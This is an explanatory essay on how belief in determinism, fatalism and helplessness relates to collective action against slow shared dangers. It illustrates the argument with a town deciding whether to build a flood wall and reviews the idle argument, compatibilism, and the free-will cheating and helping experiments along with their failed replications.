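# Belief in determinism, fatalism and support for collective action

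## What determinism, fatalism and helplessness mean

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether a person who accepts it still has any reason to make an effort, and psychologists have more recently run experiments on how the belief affects people. The practical worry is about large, slow dangers such as climate change, pandemics and advanced AI, which nobody can deal with alone.

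A town on a river has to decide whether to build a flood wall, and three residents speak at the public meeting. A determinist says the vote can come out only one way, given everything that led up to it, including the engineers' report, last spring's high water and the mood of the people in the room. She may well vote for the wall, and she expects it to hold back the water. A fatalist says the river will flood and destroy the town whether or not it builds the wall. The helpless resident has no theory of the future. He has gone to meetings about the river for years, nothing he did ever changed anything, and he does not plan to vote.

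Only the determinist has given no reason against building.

### Three beliefs that come apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as true if the way things are at one time fixes, by natural law, what happens afterwards. Human decisions are fixed in the same way as everything else. Determinism doesn't require that anyone be able to predict the result. A river can obey deterministic laws and still be unpredictable, because tiny differences upstream grow into large ones.

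Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. The same entry traces the supposed guarantee to the will of the gods, divine foreknowledge or some purpose built into the universe, rather than to ordinary causes. In everyday speech the word often means resignation, but philosophers mostly use it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, for the view that nobody ever has the power to act differently from the way they do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, finds the idea that human action has no influence on any future event "barely coherent". Fatalism about everything is hard to believe, but fatalism about a single outcome makes sense and is sometimes true, as with the next eclipse. Climate fatalism, the belief that climate change cannot be stopped, is also about a single outcome, and it can be checked by studying the climate.

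Fatalism does not follow from determinism. If the town builds its wall, it does so because people feared the water, argued and voted, and a determinist counts those fears and arguments among the causes. Researchers use the term "bypassing" for the mistake of thinking determinism means that a person's beliefs, wishes and decisions have no effect on what happens. The ancient idle argument, that effort is pointless because what is fated will happen anyway, invites the same mistake.

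Belief in free will is the belief that people can choose and control what they do. In *Belief in Free Will*, Seto (2026) reports that ordinary people understand free will as the ability to make choices and determine outcomes without constraint. She adds that psychologists like her study how the belief affects people, not whether it is true.

A person can hold any one of the three beliefs without the others. Someone can believe that only one future is possible, conclude that nobody chooses freely, and still expect a wall to keep water out. Someone else can be sure that God has doomed the town while attributing nearly everything else, including human decisions, to chance. That person is a fatalist who believes in neither determinism nor free will. Many people think that the vote is open, that the voters control it and that the wall would work. People can also combine the beliefs, as when a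 resident thinks that the town is free to vote either way but will flood whatever it decides.

### Compatibilism and free will scepticism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments that determinism threatens free will. The first is that if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, a councillor who voted against the wall could not have voted for it, and freedom seems to need that alternative. The second is that conditions long before the councillor was born were enough to produce her vote, so she cannot be its ultimate source.

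Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely even if determinism is true. In an early version, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, a person is free when nothing stops her from doing what she wants. A councillor who votes as she wishes is therefore free, even if determinism is true, while one who votes with a gun at her head is not. This version is too simple, because a person who is hallucinating may also do what she wants unhindered. Later compatibilists have added requirements, such as the ability to recognise and respond to reasons.

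Free will scepticism is the view that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame or praise. In *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom say the view concerns what philosophers call basic desert, in which a person deserves blame just because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her does any good. A sceptic need not be a determinist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), many recent sceptics argue that chance would give people no more control over their actions than fixed causes do. They also accept much of ordinary responsibility. The philosopher Bruce Waller separates deserving blame from taking charge, as when someone agrees to organise a conference and puts in the work. A free will sceptic could take charge in this sense, for example by chairing a flood-wall committee.

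### Helplessness, control and efficacy

Helplessness means giving up because one expects one's actions to make no difference. The word became a technical term through experiments in which animals that had been unable to stop electric shocks later failed to escape shocks even when they could.

Locus of control is a broader, habitual expectation about what controls the events in one's life. The psychologist Julian Rotter described it in *Generalized expectancies for internal versus external control of reinforcement* (1966). People with an internal locus think that what happens to them results mostly from their own behaviour and qualities, while people with an external locus attribute it to outside forces. A later questionnaire divides external control into control by powerful other people and control by chance.

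Self-efficacy is the narrower belief that I can do what is needed. Collective efficacy is the belief that we can do it together. A person can easily have one without the other. For example, a resident may be quite sure that she can pay her share and fill sandbags, but equally sure that the town will never agree on a plan.

Belief in free will concerns whether people have a choice at all, which makes it different from each of these. *Development and validation of a measure of free will belief*, a 2009 thesis by Carey, reports a correlation of only 0.35 between free will belief and internal locus of control among 161 people. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation.) Squaring the correlation shows that the two share about 12% of their variation, so a person's answers on one are a poor guide to their answers on the other.

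### How psychologists measure the beliefs

Most of the research relies on two questionnaires. Delroy Paulhus and Jasmine Carey published the Free Will and Determinism scale, or FAD-Plus, in 2011. Respondents rate 27 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers yield four scores. *The free will inventory* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) introduced the other questionnaire. Its core has 15 statements rated on a seven-point scale, five for each of three scores.

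| Questionnaire | Score | A typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| FAD-Plus | Free will | People fully control their decisions |
| FAD-Plus | Scientific determinism | A person's genes settle that person's future |
| FAD-Plus | Fatalistic determinism | Trying hard will not change one's destiny |
| FAD-Plus | Unpredictability | Life is mostly random, so it is hard to foresee |
| Free Will Inventory | Free will | People can always do something other than what they do |
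| Free Will Inventory | Determinism | From the Big Bang on, events could unfold in only one way |
| Free Will Inventory | Dualism | There is more to the mind than biological machinery |

The separate scores correct a fault in earlier questionnaires. One from 1982 made people choose between strong belief in free will and strong belief in determinism, so people who believed in both could not answer accurately.

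Some of the FAD-Plus labels are misleading. Nadelhoffer and colleagues point out that the scientific determinism score mostly concerns genes and upbringing. A person can think genes determine very little and still be a determinist in the philosophers' sense. Three of the seven free will statements are about responsibility and blame, for example whether criminals bear total responsibility for the bad things they do. Someone who thinks people control their choices but dislikes blaming them will therefore get a lower free will score than her view of choice alone would give her.

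The Free Will Inventory follows the philosophical definition of determinism more closely, but it has no score for fatalism. Its developers tried to include one, but in two of the three trial rounds that contained statements about fate, answers to some of those statements clustered with answers about determinism, and the team eventually dropped them. Many people may conflate the two ideas, or the statements may have been too blunt to separate them. Researchers who use only this inventory cannot distinguish determinists who are also fatalists from those who are not. This matters because Carey suggested that the bad effects earlier researchers had attributed to belief in determinism really came from its overlap with belief in fate.

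In a sample of 330 Americans, scores for free will and determinism on the final version were not significantly correlated. This is consistent with ordinary people being compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if determinism is true, but answers to more specific questions are mixed. *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will* (Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 2014) reports that 79% agreed with a definition of free will as the ability to choose differently even if everything leading up to the choice were exactly the same, an ability that determinism rules out. On average, people also agreed that they could have free will even if scientists discovered all the laws of human behaviour. The researchers declined to say whether the public is compatibilist, which seems right.

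Outright fatalism looks less common, at least where researchers have asked. Caspar, Verdin and colleagues (2017), in *What Do You Believe In?*, gave a French version of the FAD-Plus to 711 people recruited through social networks. Average scores out of 5 were about 3.2 for free will, 2.8 for scientific determinism and 2 for fatalistic determinism. Comparing such averages between countries is risky because the statements may not measure the same beliefs in each language. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the measurement invariance of Free Will and Determinism Plus scale*, compared Chinese, Japanese, French and English data and found that most of the statements related differently to the underlying beliefs across languages. In a Chinese sample of 188, free will belief correlated with internal locus of control at 0.58, well above Carey's figure, so the translated score may capture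 a somewhat different idea.

### Reading an effect size

Experimenters in this field usually give one group a text, a set of statements or a video meant to weaken belief in free will (an anti-free-will message), and give another group something neutral. They report the result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary around their group's average.

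Suppose that 50 people read an anti-free-will message and 50 read a neutral text, and everyone then fills in the free will part of the FAD-Plus. (This step is a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the experiment changed the belief it set out to change.) The neutral group averages 3.2 and the other group 2.9, and the standard deviation in both is 0.6, about what Caspar and colleagues found in their larger sample. Then:

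(3.2 − 2.9) / 0.6 = 0.5

The correction multiplies this by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people. For N = 100, the factor is 0.992 and g is 0.496. With ten people in each group, g would be 0.479.

With a g of 0.5, the two groups' scores still overlap a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of the people who read the anti-free-will message will score above the neutral group's average. Women in the Belgian sample scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than men on fatalistic determinism, which is a more ordinary size for a difference.

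Wording alone can change such figures. In *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Two Japanese-Translated Scales*, the gap between average belief in free will and average belief in fate was 1.28 standard deviations with one translation of the FAD-Plus and 0.61 with the other.

### Why long-term shared risks are a hard case

A thirsty person who reaches for a glass learns within a second whether reaching works. A town that builds a flood wall may wait forty years for a flood to test it, and some of the people who paid for the wall will die before then. Until the flood comes, dry years look much the same with or without the wall, so residents who think the effort is wasted see little evidence that they are wrong.

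Each contribution is also tiny. If a town's 10,000 households split the cost equally, each pays 0.01% of it. Success depends on the other households too, since the river can get through any gap in the wall.

What one household does therefore makes almost no difference, even though what the whole town does matters. A resident who sees how little one household can contribute may conclude, like the helpless man, that his actions make no difference, without holding any view about causes or fate. A survey that finds only that people are passive about a shared danger therefore does not show which belief, if any, made them passive. The difference between one household's effect and the town's also means that a laboratory test of a quick, private act, such as cheating for a few dollars, is only indirect evidence about whether people will pay for the wall.

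There are four main views about the effects of believing in determinism. Some warn that it makes people try less and help others less, while others reply that determinism does not make action pointless. Some free will sceptics go further and argue that doubting free will would improve public policy. The fourth view is that what matters is people's belief in their power over the particular danger. Which view is right depends on whether people take determinism to mean fatalism, whether changing their belief in free will changes what they do, whether people who think climate change is unstoppable do less about it, and whether belief in a fixed future makes people passive.

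## The warning that belief in determinism weakens effort and helping

In the late 2000s a group of social psychologists began to warn that people who lose their belief in free will cheat more, help less and try less hard. The warning does not depend on whether free will exists. The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks free will in the fullest sense does not exist, but he shares the worry and concludes that most people are better off believing in free will.

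If they are right, belief in determinism puts the flood wall at risk by weakening the kind of effort needed to build it.

### How doubt about free will could make people try less

Suppose a resident has promised to fill sandbags on Saturday. On Friday night she reads a passage from *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, a 1994 book in which the Nobel Prize-winning scientist Francis Crick argues that free will is an illusion. He claims that people's brains cause their choices and that their sense of deciding freely is a side effect of how the brain works. She goes to bed feeling less in control of her actions. In the morning it is raining, and getting up would take self-control, which is unpleasant. She now sees less point in making the effort because she thinks she will do whatever her brain was going to make her do anyway, so she stays in bed.

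Stillman, Baumeister and colleagues (2010) explained the reasoning behind this warning in *Personal Philosophy and Personnel Achievement*. They relied on a then-influential theory that self-control uses up a limited supply of energy. On this theory, resisting a lazy or selfish impulse takes more energy than giving in, so people need a reason to resist. Belief in free will gives them one, since it implies that more than one outcome is possible. Stillman and colleagues thought that ordinary people see determinism as close to fatalism, and that people who think they cannot change what is about to happen have little reason to try. The warning could be right even though determinism does not imply fatalism, because people who read Crick can mistakenly infer fatalism and act on it.

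The idea had some indirect support before anyone tested it. In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) cite an experiment in which ten-year-olds did well on one task and then failed a much harder one. Children who thought they had done well on the first task because they were clever put less effort into a third task than those who thought they had done well because they worked hard. If people try less when they think a fixed trait decides how well they do, they might also try less when they think everything about them is fixed.

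Believing in determinism could also do harm more simply, by giving people an excuse. The resident may have the energy to help and see the point of sandbags, but tell herself that nobody can blame her for staying in bed. To find out which explanation is right, Schooler and colleagues tested whether people who read messages against free will do worse at mentally tiring tasks, as they should if such messages drain self-control. The results were mixed. Among 63 people who tried not to think about a purple elephant, those who had read an article against free will did no worse than those who had read one in favour of it. Among 60 people who did arithmetic, those who had read the case against free will took longer to get a similar number of answers right.

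The same team found some support for the claim that people feel less in charge of themselves. In an online study of 314 people, those who read the Crick passage gave lower ratings of their own self-control and had a less internal locus of control. Two other online studies used a newspaper article against free will by the evolutionary theorist Jerry Coyne, which had no such effect.

Calvinists do not fit this account easily. They believed that God had already settled who would go to heaven, yet they were famous for working hard. Stillman and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that Calvinists worked to convince themselves and others that they were among the chosen. Smilansky doubts that they really absorbed the doctrine, because they held one another strictly accountable. Whichever explanation is right, people can profess a belief in a fixed future and still work hard.

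### The cheating experiments

The warning became famous because of two experiments on cheating. In the first, Vohs and Schooler gave each of 30 students a passage from Crick's book, either the attack on free will or a passage about consciousness that did not mention free will. The students then did 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenter told them that a glitch would make the answer to each problem appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly.

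Students who had read the text arguing against free will let the answer appear on an average of 14 of the 20 problems, compared with 9.7 for the other students. If the two groups were equal in size, this difference is a Hedges' g of about 0.86, which is large. The students who read that text also scored lower on belief in free will, at 13.6 compared with 16.8, and this difference statistically accounted for the extra cheating. The two groups' scores for belief in fate did not differ.

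In this task, doing nothing counted as cheating. Vohs and Schooler conceded that the passage might have made students passive rather than dishonest, and treated this as a flaw to fix in the next experiment. But the possibility of passivity is more relevant than dishonesty to whether a town will build its wall.

In the second experiment, with 122 students, participants had to act in order to cheat. Some read 15 statements against free will, one of which called people "biological computers", and thought about each for a minute. Others read statements in favour of free will, or dull facts about subjects such as sugar cane. They then worked on 15 problems from a graduate entrance exam, for a dollar per correct answer. The experimenter pretended to remember a meeting and left the students to mark their own work, shred their answer sheets and pay themselves from an envelope of dollar coins. In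 two further conditions the experimenter did the marking, which showed how much honest students would earn.

The students who read the statements against free will and marked their own work took more money than everyone else. Those who read the statements in favour of free will took about as much as those who read about sugar cane, so there was no sign that strengthening belief in free will makes people more honest.

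Because of the shredder, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each small group of students had taken, and one or two students stealing in each group could have produced the result. The published analysis counted all 119 students with usable data as separate observations. A version with corrected statistics has 72 observations and weaker evidence. The p-value for the overall difference among the five conditions rose from below 0.01 to 0.068. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.) The p-value for the comparison between the students who took the most and everyone else was still 0.01.

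Vohs and Schooler cautioned that they had studied only modest misbehaviour, and that believing in determinism might also make people more compassionate, for example towards the mentally ill. They still thought that, if the effect was real, researchers had to find ways of "insulating the public against this danger". They noted that the share of students who admitted using a cheat sheet in an exam rose from 34% in 1969 to 68% in 1989, while from the 1960s to the 1990s people came to feel less in control of what happened to them. This is thin evidence, because many other things changed in those decades and feeling in control of what happens to you is not the same as believing in free will.

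### Helping, aggression and work

*Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free* (Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall, 2009) extended the idea to how people treat each other. In the first study, students who had read statements against free will were less willing to help people in imaginary situations. The second study measured students' existing beliefs, and those who believed less in free will offered less help. In the third, students who had read the statements against free will gave more hot salsa to a person who disliked spicy food. Psychologists use the amount of salsa given as a harmless measure of aggression.

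The evidence on helping is weaker than it first looks. In 2023, Genschow repeated versions of Baumeister and colleagues' first two studies and again found that people who believed in free will were more willing to help. But belief in dualism, the idea that the mind is more than biological machinery, predicted helping best. Schooler and colleagues had an actor ask 45 people for help and secretly timed how long they gave it. An article against free will lowered their belief in free will but did not change how long they helped.

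The main evidence on effort comes from Stillman and colleagues, who measured beliefs without trying to change them. Among 143 students, belief in free will correlated at 0.33 with how well they expected to do in their careers, but that could just mean that confident people agree with confident statements. The second study is better because a supervisor, not the participants, judged performance. People waiting for work at a day-labour agency completed a questionnaire, and the supervisor rated 65 of them on effort, reliability and general performance. Belief in free will correlated at 0.30 with the overall rating. Life satisfaction, energy and belief in hard work as a virtue did not predict the ratings.

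The study had only 65 workers, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.51. The belief score is also hard to interpret because it combined answers from a whole questionnaire, which covers fate, scientific causes and chance as well as free will. The workers with poor ratings may therefore have been fatalists rather than determinists. Job performance could also influence belief, as Stillman and colleagues say, because someone who does well at work has good reason to think that people control how things turn out.

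*The freedom to excel* (2015) deals with part of this problem by measuring belief before grades. Among 614 students, stronger belief in free will at the start of a semester predicted better grades at the end, even after the researchers accounted for self-control. Earlier success at school could still have produced both the belief and the grades.

Baumeister and Brewer (2012), in *Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, summarised research linking disbelief to dishonesty, selfishness, aggression and conformity, and to less helping, less recycling and worse performance at work. Only recycling much resembles action on a large shared danger. Baumeister and Brewer overstate the evidence on work when they write that disbelief "has been shown" to reduce performance, because Stillman and colleagues could not tell whether belief affected performance or performance affected belief.

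Attempts to replicate the early experiments have mostly failed. The failures include a series of five studies, with between 162 and 982 people each, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 2020). Researchers still repeat the warning. *Agency, Justice, and Morality* (Andrade, 2026) reports as an experimental finding that weakening belief in free will increases dishonesty and reduces empathy. Andrade adds that strong belief in personal control can also do harm, by increasing the stigma that people with obesity or mental illness face.

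### The lever and the drowning child

Stealing dollar coins and serving hot salsa are actions, but a town lacks a flood wall because people didn't act. *Free will and trolley dilemmas* (Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo, 2026) comes closer to this kind of inaction, with three studies of 88 Venezuelan university students each. Half the students spent 25 minutes reading a simplified Spanish version of Crick's attack on free will and 20 minutes summarising it, while the other half did the same with a neutral text about the brain. Five minutes later, they answered yes or no to a single moral question.

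Students in the first study said whether they would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to save the five was to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In the third, a child was drowning in a pond, and saving the child would ruin the student's expensive shoes.

| Would the student... | After the determinist text | After the neutral text | p-value |
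|---|---|---|---|
| pull the lever? | 33 of 44 | 41 of 44 | 0.039 |
| push the man? | 7 of 44 | 9 of 44 | 0.78 |
| save the child? | 38 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 0.026 |

Andrade and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call "moral inertia", in which a person who feels less like a cause of events becomes reluctant to interfere with them. Her principles need not change, and she may still think that the child's life matters more than the shoes. They compare moral inertia to helplessness. If it is real, a town at risk of flooding should worry about it, because preventing a flood requires people to act.

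The evidence for this warning is fragile. In the first study, the p-value would have been 0.068 if one more student who had read the determinist text had pulled the lever. In the third study, it would have been 0.055 with one more rescuer. Both results would then have missed the usual 0.05 threshold.

The lever question is also a poor test of passivity because pulling the lever kills someone, so a student may refuse on principle. The pond question is a much better test, since hardly anyone objects on principle to ruining shoes, but the whole effect there consists of six people. On the footbridge, inertia ought to have made students less willing to push. Andrade and colleagues suggest that horror at pushing a man to his death outweighed everything else. Only nine of the 44 students in the neutral group were willing to push, so the number had little room to fall, and this study provides almost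 no evidence about inertia either way.

Andrade and colleagues did not check whether the text changed what the students believed, so they accept that their study can show only the effect of reading a determinist text. Schooler and colleagues admit that such texts often hint at fatalism as well. The choices were also imaginary, and the student at the pond can save the child alone and will soon know whether it worked, unlike a household deciding whether to pay for the wall.

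### Smilansky's defence of the illusion

Most of the psychologists only warn that belief in determinism weakens effort and helping. Some go a little further. In-Mind's *Free Will in Social Psychology* suggests that the experiments help explain why societies would support belief in free will even if it is false. Smilansky argues in *Free Will, Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality Of Illusion* that the illusion of free will is morally necessary.

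Smilansky thinks that nobody has libertarian free will, which requires that earlier causes leave a person's choice open and which determinism would therefore rule out. He grants that compatibilists are partly right, and that a decent society must treat a councillor who votes as she wishes differently from one who votes with a gun to her head. But he thinks that even the first councillor's control is shallow, because she did not make herself the kind of person who votes that way. He believes that people who fully took this in would lose much of what supports their moral lives.

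Part of Smilansky's argument is about motivation. Suppose the council tells residents that turning up with sandbags is vital, but also that anyone who stays at home will deserve no blame, because nobody ever deserves blame. The residents then know before they decide that they will have an excuse, and Smilansky expects many of them to use it. Unlike the explanation based on drained self-control, this argument doesn't depend on people confusing determinism with fatalism. A resident can understand that sandbags work and that her decision matters, and still find it easier to stay at home if she thinks nobody could justly resent her for it.

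The rest of Smilansky's argument is about value. A mother who spends decades in poverty bringing up her children seems to deserve deep gratitude, but he thinks it makes little sense if her sacrifices were only the result of earlier causes. He also thinks the rule against punishing innocent people depends on the idea that people lose their protection from punishment only by freely doing wrong. No society has tried to live without these ideas, so he thinks it would be reckless to persuade the public to drop them.

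The obvious objection is that this asks officials and experts to mislead the public. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* argues that Smilansky's view could motivate systematic deception, which would be neither possible nor desirable, and that people would live better without the false belief. Smilansky can reply that nobody needs to plant the illusion, because most people already have it, and that those who know better can often just say nothing. But anyone can buy Crick's book, and a teacher whose pupils have read it and ask her about it must either tell them what she thinks or deceive them. Deception is also a particular risk in a town that faces a flood, because residents would have less reason to trust the river forecasts of a council that had misled them about their own minds.

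Smilansky's proposal also depends on the truth doing serious harm that no honest explanation could prevent. If people try less only because they mistake determinism for fatalism, teachers and officials could correct the mistake without lying. That would not resolve his worry about excuses, since someone who understands determinism can still use it to excuse their behavior.

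## The reply that determinism does not make action pointless

Philosophers have been answering the idle argument for about 2,200 years. They reply that a determinist can vote for a flood wall without contradicting herself, because earlier causes may determine both that the town builds the wall and that the wall keeps the water out. If they are right, anyone who gives up because of determinism has made a mistake in reasoning.

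### The sick man and the doctor

The oldest surviving full version is in Cicero's *De Fato* (*On Fate*), which the Roman statesman wrote in 44 BC. It concerns a sick man who wonders whether to call a doctor:

1. If fate has settled that he will recover, he will recover with or without a doctor.
2. If fate has settled that he will not recover, he will stay ill with or without a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
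4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero says philosophers call the argument idle because anyone who followed it would never do anything. He adds that the argument does not need the word "fate", since it can start instead from the idea that it has always been true, or always been false, that the man will recover. The Christian theologian Origen gave almost the same version in *Against Celsus* in the third century. He was answering a critic who, he thought, believed that predictions cause the events they predict.

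According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism, the argument was originally meant to show what would follow if fatalism were true, not to prove fatalism. This made it useful against the Stoic philosophers, who held that everything happens by fate. Hardly anyone is willing to give up doctors, so a belief that implies doctors are useless looks absurd.

The argument goes wrong in the words "with or without a doctor". A determinist can agree that the man will recover and that he will either call a doctor or not, which is true of anyone who gets better. But to conclude that calling a doctor is pointless, we would need to know that he would recover even if he didn't call one, and determinism doesn't imply that.

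### Chrysippus on outcomes that need an act

Chrysippus, who led the Stoics in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate and still thought people should call doctors. Cicero reports his reasoning. Some facts are simple, in that they will come about whatever anyone does. Others are "co-fated", meaning they are fated only together with the acts that bring them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, he is also fated to sleep with a woman, so it makes no sense to say that he will have the son "whether or not" he does. If Milo is going to wrestle at the Olympic games, he will have an opponent. In the same way, the doctor's visit is as much a part of a sick man's fate as his recovery.

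Origen made the same point with a parody. The idle argument would imply that a man who wants children has no need to sleep with a woman, because he is fated either to have children or not to. This conclusion is obviously wrong, and the argument about the doctor has the same form.

Chrysippus's example of a simple fact was that Socrates would die on a certain day. This was a poor example because Socrates's death depended on what people did. An Athenian jury sentenced him to drink hemlock, and his friends had offered to help him escape. An eclipse would have been a better example. But Chrysippus was right to allow for simple facts, because his reply does not show that effort always works. One has to know something about a disease to tell whether recovery from it depends on a doctor.

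Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought the idle argument careless and replaced it with another. He argued that if everything has earlier causes, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. This argument is about freedom, and people still disagree about it. Even someone who accepts that earlier causes leave nothing in our power can see that medicine cures people and so has a reason to call the doctor.

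### Lazy reason

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz called the idle argument "lazy reason". He replied, much like Chrysippus, that an event happens because someone does what leads to it, and that if the event is written down in advance, so is its cause. He added that lazy reason would also justify drinking something delicious that one knows is poisoned, since by that reasoning the drinker will die anyway if his death is written, and the poison can't hurt him if it isn't.

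Leibniz also noticed that people use the argument selectively. In a passage that Dallas Baptist University's *Leibniz's Theodicy* reprints, he observes that they run from a house that is about to collapse, but turn to lazy reason when the danger is remote and uncertain and the remedy is unpleasant. When they are told to eat a healthier diet, they say that their days are numbered, yet they try even the most absurd cures once they fall ill.

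A flood in forty years' time is remote and uncertain, and taxes are unpleasant. If Leibniz is right, residents may talk about fate because they have already decided not to pay for the wall. In that case, correcting their logic would not get it built. He offered no evidence beyond his own observation, but the possibility matters when a study finds that fatalists do less, because their fatalism could be an excuse for inaction instead of its cause.

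### Fatalism about one's own character

John Stuart Mill thought that human actions have causes just as other events do. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he took this to mean only that someone who knew a person's character and motives completely could predict what that person would do. He wrote that a fatalist believes this too but also thinks there is no use in struggling against what is coming, though he added that "nobody is a consistent Fatalist".

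Mill blamed the confusion on the word "necessity", which people apply both to causes that nothing can stop and to causes that can be stopped. A person who gets no food will die whatever anyone does. A person who has swallowed poison will die unless somebody gives an antidote or pumps the stomach. Both deaths have causes, but only the first is necessary in the everyday sense. Mill thought human actions were like the poisoning, because another motive can nearly always counteract the one pushing a person towards an act.

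Mill then turned to a subtler fatalism about one's own character, which he attributed to followers of the social reformer Robert Owen. They taught that a person's character is made for him and not by him, so wishing it were different is useless. Residents of a town may reason the same way, agreeing that a wall would keep out the river but saying that theirs has never been the sort of town that plans ahead and never will be.

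Mill called it "a grand error" to conclude that people cannot change their own character because circumstances form it. One of those circumstances, he argued, is a person's own wish to change. People cannot become different just by willing it, but they can put themselves in situations that will change them, as parents and teachers do for children. A follower of Owen could answer that the wish itself comes from circumstances nobody chose. Mill agreed but said it didn't matter, because only someone who wishes to change can be discouraged by the thought that he can't, and that person already has what he needs to begin.

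The issue was personal for Mill because, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) explains, his whole ideal of life rested on people's ability to form their own characters. Yet he conceded that most determinists were to some extent fatalists in their feelings, and that belief in free will had given people a stronger drive to improve themselves, which supports the warning about determinism. He thought determinism discouraged people only because they misunderstood it, but that even determinists often did so.

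Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, gave a modern version of the reply in *Elbow Room* (1984). He describes a man who has jumped off the Golden Gate Bridge and wonders on the way down whether it was a good idea. Deliberation is useless to this man because he is already falling. But if determinism is true, it was just as true when he was standing on the bridge, where deliberation could have saved him. Whether deliberation is useless therefore depends on the details of a situation, and determinism cannot be the reason because it applies equally to every situation.

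### The flood wall in numbers

Suppose that a wall costs 10 (in millions of dollars, for example) and that a flood would do 100 of damage. Over the life of the wall, the chance of a flood is 0.05 if the town builds it and 0.6 if it doesn't. A fatalist at the public meeting could present the town's losses like this:

| | The town floods | The town stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | 110 | 10 |
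| Do not build | 100 | 0 |

He argues that the town saves 10 by not building the wall, whether it is going to flood or stay dry, and that the wall is therefore a waste of money.

Every number in his table is correct. His mistake is to compare the two choices one column at a time, which works only if the chance of a flood is the same whatever the town does. If it were the same, say p, the average loss to expect would be 10 + 100p with the wall and 100p without it, and he would be right for every value of p. But the wall changes the chance. The expected losses are:

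With the wall: 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15

Without the wall: 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 60

The wall is worth building if it lowers the chance of a flood by more than 10 percentage points, and it lowers the chance by 55.

The mistake is easier to see in a table that lists what the river does instead of what happens to the town. We assume that building the wall does not affect how high the river rises.

| Highest water level | Chance | Loss with the wall | Loss without the wall |
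|---|---|---|---|
| Over the top of the wall | 0.05 | 110 | 100 |
| Over the bank but below the top of the wall | 0.55 | 10 | 100 |
| Within the banks | 0.40 | 10 | 0 |

The expected losses are still 15 with the wall and 60 without it. Not building saves 10 if the river is very high or low, but it costs 90 if the river reaches the level in the middle row, which is the most likely one. The fatalist's table has no separate entry for that level, which falls in his dry column if the town builds the wall and in his flood column if it doesn't.

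The town's decision has causes, such as last spring's high water and an engineer's report. That does not change the engineer's figures, because she worked them out from the height of the wall, the behaviour of the river and the value of the houses. If determinism is true, the height the river will reach is also already settled. The chances then describe what the engineer does not know, as they do for a coin that has landed but is still under someone's hand.

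Engineers routinely work out what would happen without a wall by taking it out of their model and running the same equations again. Those equations are usually deterministic themselves. This is a reply to a determinist who might worry that, because only one of the two choices will ever happen, the figure for the other describes nothing real.

If high water makes towns build walls, towns with walls will tend to have dangerous rivers, and a survey might even find more floods there than in towns without walls. That comparison could mislead the residents, who need figures for their own river, with and without a wall. This statistical problem would arise even if people's choices had no earlier causes.

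### Which step in the argument fails

Philosophers agree that "either way" reasoning can go wrong, but disagree about which step is at fault. Much of the recent debate concerns Michael Dummett's example of a Londoner who hears wartime air-raid sirens. He reasons that any precautions will fail if he is going to be killed and are unnecessary if he is not, so taking them is pointless.

Robert Stalnaker, whom Charlow quotes in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, thought the mistake was in combining the two halves of the argument. It is reasonable to infer that if the man is killed, his precautions will have failed. But this inference is not a strict deduction, and only strict deductions can be combined in this way.

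Charlow thinks this does not solve the whole problem, and gives the example of a smoker who would rather smoke than not if she will get cancer, and also if she will stay healthy. Both preferences are sensible, and neither relies on a faulty deduction. Yet it does not follow that she should smoke, because smoking causes cancer. Charlow concludes that even modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from "if A, then B" and A, can lead from acceptable statements to an unacceptable one when the outcome depends on the act.

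Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, keeps modus ponens and places the mistake in the last step. Bledin grants the fatalist that, whether or not the Londoner is going to be killed, he is better off staying at the table. It still doesn't follow that he is better off staying, because what a person is better off doing depends on what he knows. In each half of the argument, the Londoner reasons as if he knew whether he will die, but he doesn't know this when he has to decide.

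Bledin also calculates the expected value of each choice. A large bomb kills the man wherever he is, a small one kills him only if he stays at the table, and if there is no bomb he lives either way. The three cases are equally likely. If living is worth 100, dying is worth −100, and going to the shelter reduces the value by 1, then going to the shelter is worth about 32 on average and staying about −33. The small bomb corresponds to the river that rises over the bank but not over the wall, because in both cases the outcome depends on the precaution.

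It makes no difference to the town which of the three philosophers is right about the logic. All three reject the conclusion that action is pointless, and following it would lead to large expected losses.

### Deliberating about a choice that is already settled

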